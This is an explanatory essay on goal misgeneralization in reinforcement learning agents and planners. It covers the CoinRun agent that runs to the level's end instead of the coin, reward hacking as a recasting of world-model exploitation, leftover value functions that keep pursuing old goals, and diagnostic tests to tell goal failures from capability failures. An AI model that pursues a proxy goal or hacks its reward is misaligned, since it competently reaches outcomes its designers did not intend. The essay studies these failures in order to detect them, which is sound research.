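In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skills but was no longer using them to pursue the intended goal.

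They call this goal misgeneralization. The agent earns little reward in a new situation because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimize a different reward. To make "appearing to optimize" precise, they borrow a method from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. It compares two descriptions of an observed path τ. One treats the system as an agent that pursues some reward R, and the other as a device d, a fixed rule that maps observations to actions:

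p_agent(τ) = sum over rewards R of [ prior(R) × p(τ | R) ]

p_device(τ) = sum over devices d of [ prior(d) × p(τ | d) ]

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new situation is low and p_agent exceeds p_device on average. Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on constructed paths in a 20-by-20 grid, where any reachable square could be the goal. The agent description had a probability of 99.99% for paths that led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. It had a probability of 7% for paths that imitated a policy with one memorized route and random movement elsewhere, which indicates a capability failure.

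Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, while its behaviour fits some other goal. "Capable" means that someone could tune the system to do the task well quickly, compared with training it from scratch. The system does not need an internal representation of the other goal. In one of their examples, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected penalties, which they class as goal misgeneralization. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they class as a capability failure.

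*CoinRun* (2023) gives a stricter definition. The agent must maximize the same wrong reward during and after training. This can look like maximizing the right reward during training, but not afterwards.

These definitions do not fit reward swapping exactly, because they concern systems that had to learn their goal from training that left it ambiguous. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) attributes the risk to a proxy goal that encourages similar behaviour to the intended goal during training but not after it. A planner with a swapped reward does not have to learn the new goal, because the engineer supplies it.

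### The case for capability

Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics, and goals to understanding its reward. By that standard, the two-room robot whose model wrongly includes a hole in the wall has a capability problem. Its reward for reaching the far room is correct, but the error in its model makes the robot rank the plan through the wall above the plan through the door. The new reward and the wrong prediction fully explain the choice.

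A planner that exploits an error in its world model is like someone who walks into a glass door on the way to the garden. We wouldn't conclude from the collision that the person wanted to reach the glass.

The failures on Wall, where longer searches replaced working plans with failing ones, fit this account. In all 61 problems where Tian and colleagues could compare an earlier working plan with the final failing one, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost, so the planner was still minimizing the cost it was given. Correcting the position data behind the model's error removed most of these failures without changing the goal images or the cost formula.

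### The case for goals

Suppose the false hole is at one spot in the wall, and an observer watches the robot start from many places in the southern half of the room. Each time, the robot takes a short route to that spot and stays there. The goal "reach this spot" explains every path, and the robot's reward is low, so this could count as goal misgeneralization under the definition by Langosco and colleagues.

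That result depends on the grid test's assumption that the agent plans with the real layout. The general framework of Orseau and colleagues also allows an agent with an imperfect model of its environment. Under that framework, "it is heading for the far room and its model contains a hole" and "it is heading for the wall" explain the paths equally well. The definition in *CoinRun* would exclude the case for a different reason, since the robot never tried to reach that spot during training.

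The requirement that the system be capable of the intended goal does not settle the question either. On Wall, stopping the search earlier would have solved many of the problems that the planner ended up failing, which looks like the quick tuning that Shah and colleagues have in mind. Any other goal that the failed plans serve is harder to identify. Shah and colleagues expect a goal on which the system scores close to the best possible, and plans that end at various places on the wrong side of a wall do not suggest such a goal.

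Every planner of this kind selects plans by predicted return, including those that succeed, so an extremely high predicted return does not show that a failing planner has a different goal. The search does not favour keeping an error in the model, and once someone corrects the error, the same code picks a plan that works.

A better reason to treat exploitation like a goal failure is the harm it can do. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than capability failure because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable one only causes accidents. A planner with a false prediction falls between these cases, since it can carry out a long, well-coordinated plan with a terrible result. More computing power may help it find such a plan. An assessment of the danger should therefore consider how competently the system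 acts as well as the source of the error.

### Rewriting exploitation as reward hacking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that one can also describe every case of model exploitation as reward hacking. Model exploitation occurs when two transition models rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, and reward hacking is the same reversal between two rewards.

The proof builds the missing reward. Let π be the better policy and π′ the worse one that the model ranks higher. Count how often each policy visits each state and action in the real environment, with the usual discount, and define

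R′(s, a) = visits by π′ − visits by π

Under this reward, the return of π′ exceeds that of π by the sum of the squared differences in visits. The sum is positive because two policies with different true returns cannot have identical visits.

In the two-room example, π is the door plan that moves 1 east and 2 north, then 2 east, and π′ is the plan through the wall. Positions are enough here, and no discount applies:

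| Position the robot really reaches | Visits by the wall plan | Visits by the door plan | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), at the wall | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (3, 2), in the far room | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Under R′, the wall plan earns 2 + 2 = 4 and the door plan earns −1 − 1 = −2. An observer could therefore explain the robot's choice of the wall plan by saying that it has an accurate model and is maximizing R′. A wrong model with the right reward would explain the same choice, so behaviour alone may not show whether the failure is one of goals or of capability.

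The converse fails, because some failures of goals have no equivalent description as model exploitation. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 each time it presses a red button, and its only options are to always press red or always press blue. If it presses blue, a second reward for pressing blue can explain its choice. An error about what the buttons do cannot, because neither the reward nor the two options depend on the state.

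The theorem does not show that an exploiting planner has a second goal. The construction needs only two policies, one truly worse than the other, so it would also produce a reward for a robot that moves at random. The construction also uses visits in the real environment, which the planner cannot calculate with a wrong model. Finally, it explains one choice after the fact but does not predict what the robot will do when someone moves the goal.

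Conversely, the paper suggests that failures like the one in CoinRun can be described as exploiting a model of the training environment. The agent acts as if the coin were still at the end of the level.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that for any policy and any reward, some "planner" turns that reward into that policy. They use "planner" to mean everything that connects reward to behaviour, including false beliefs. Preferring the simplest explanation does not resolve the ambiguity. One very simple explanation assigns a reward of 1 to whichever action the system actually takes, and a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Another reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner minimize it, which produces the same behaviour from the opposite goal. Observing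 the system in more environments does not remove the ambiguity either, so an observer needs assumptions beyond the observed behaviour.

### Three tests for a planner

An engineer can do more than observe a planner, because its parts are replaceable. No published procedure seems to separate goal failures from capability failures after a reward swap, but three comparisons would go a long way:

1. **True simulator.** Run the same planner with the same reward, but replace the learned model with the true simulator. A failure caused by wrong predictions should disappear.
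2. **Another reward.** Keep the learned model and change the reward again. A leftover goal should keep pulling the robot in the same direction, while a wrong prediction should matter only under some rewards.
3. **Predicted and true return.** Score the chosen plan's predicted states and its real states with the new reward alone. A large gap points to the model. If the two agree but the planner passed over a plan with a higher predicted return, something other than the new reward influenced the choice.

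The table applies them to two failures of the two-room robot, using the plans from earlier examples. In the first, the robot is supposed to reach the far room, but its model wrongly includes a hole in the wall. In the second, the robot is supposed to avoid the chaser and its model is correct, but an old value function still adds 10 points to any plan that ends beyond the door.

| | False hole in the wall | Leftover value function |
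|---|---|---|
| What the robot does | Pushes against the wall | Walks into the chaser's room |
| True simulator | Goes through the door | Still walks into the chaser's room |
| New reward for staying near the start | Stays near the start | Still goes through the door |
| Predicted and true return | −3 and −8 | 8 and 8, although another plan had a predicted return of 13 |

In the third row, the reward is the negative of the distance from the starting point. Going west and then south earns −3, the most of any plan. The best plan through the door earns −6, but the old value function raises its score to 4.

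The simulator test resembles an argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) about planners with a learned transition model and a learned reward model. Improving the transition model would probably reduce capability failures, but it could make goal failures worse if the reward model is biased, because the system would plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

The two-room robot can show this too. Suppose it has the leftover value function and its model wrongly predicts that the door is shut. No plan appears to end beyond the door, so none gets the extra 10 points. The robot goes north and then west, which earns 13. If the engineer corrects the model, this removes the error that had kept the robot from pursuing the old goal. Plans through the door then score 18, so the robot takes one and its true return falls to 8.

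Each comparison can mislead on its own. A failure that persists in the true simulator may come from a weak search or from a value function trained badly for the new reward. Badly trained value functions made offline methods collapse in the edge-of-reach experiments, even with perfect dynamics. Changing the reward only once may miss an error that matters under other rewards. If the planner uses a learned reward predictor, its estimate of a plan's return mixes errors about states with errors about reward, so the return comparison needs the intended reward for both calculations.

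### Four kinds of failure

| What happens after the swap | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The robot moves incoherently | Capability failure | No goal explains its movements well |
| A confident plan ends on the wrong side of a wall | Capability failure, though it can look like a goal failure | The model ranks the plan highest under the new reward, and with correct predictions the planner would drop it |
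| The model predicts success for actions that fail | False belief shaped by an old goal | The reward is new, but the data taught the model to expect what the demonstrators wanted |
| An old value function or reward predictor still scores the plans | Goal failure | It favours the old goal even if every predicted state is correct |

A low score does not show that an agent moved incoherently, because the turning ant that earned a low return with unpenalized MBPO may have either stumbled or run well in a wrong direction. That direction was probably not straight ahead, since running straight would have earned much more.

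A model that predicts success for actions that fail is the hardest case to classify, because the tests give conflicting results. Planning in the true simulator would expose the failures, which suggests a capability problem. But changing the reward would reveal a consistent bias toward the old outcome, as with the model that never predicts spilled water. The old goal influenced which recordings the model was trained on, and the result is a wrong prediction. CureWM partly corrected the bias with new data alone, which supports calling it a belief rather than a goal.

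The models that Xu and colleagues tested also show that this case is close to a leftover goal. Ctrl-World's optimistic videos are false predictions. But if an engineer swapped the reward and kept choosing plans by Cosmos Policy's estimate of success at the old task, the failure would come from a leftover goal (the last row of the table).

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* would count a reward predictor like PlaNet's as an internally represented goal if it has learned a robust representation of desirable outcomes. PlaNet's planner maximizes whatever the predictor outputs, so outdated predictions in the LoCA experiments gave it an outdated goal, even though they could also be called false beliefs about the reward, which the agent had to learn from experience.

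### When beliefs and goals are hard to separate

All of this assumes that a system's beliefs and goals are separate, which may not be true of trained networks. Langosco and colleagues found an example in their CoinRun agent, which consists of a policy and a value function that were trained together. The value function gave its highest scores to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. When the experimenters made that wall passable, the policy ran through it in all 114 cases where the agent reached it. The two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin, so there may be no good answer to the question of which one was the agent's goal.

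A world model can also combine the two kinds of failure. If training on an old reward merged the two corners of the far room into one state, the planner cannot find the charger under the new reward. This is a capability failure because planning with the true simulator would fix it, but it arose because pursuing the old goal did not require telling the corners apart.

An explicit reward removes part of the difficulty of answering this question. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes how policies, goals and world models are related. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model. The paper proves that a model can also be derived from a policy and its goals, at least for an agent competent at many multi-stage goals.

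Their method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. The choice indicates which goal the agent is more likely to achieve, and many such choices narrow down the probability P of a particular transition. If the agent achieves every goal of up to n stages at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in the estimate of P is at most

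√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If an agent does at least half as well as the best agent on goals of up to 101 stages, the estimate of a true probability of 50% will be off by at most 10 percentage points.

The result assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partly random policies but also describes a limit. If every state looks the same to the agent, the best policies may not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover those probabilities from the policies. The guarantee is also weaker for a planner that exploits model errors, because such a planner is incompetent at some goals.

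With a model-based planner, though, an engineer doesn't have to infer the model from behaviour. They can read the reward formula and compare the model's predictions with what happens. The reward specifies the goal, so the engineer still has to find out whether the model is wrong and whether any part of the planner besides the reward still scores plans.

This reply works best when the reward is a formula over named quantities, such as the robot's position. It is weaker for goal images, because the user may choose the right image, but training determines what counts as being near it. The measure of success can therefore be wrong even if the model predicts every step correctly.
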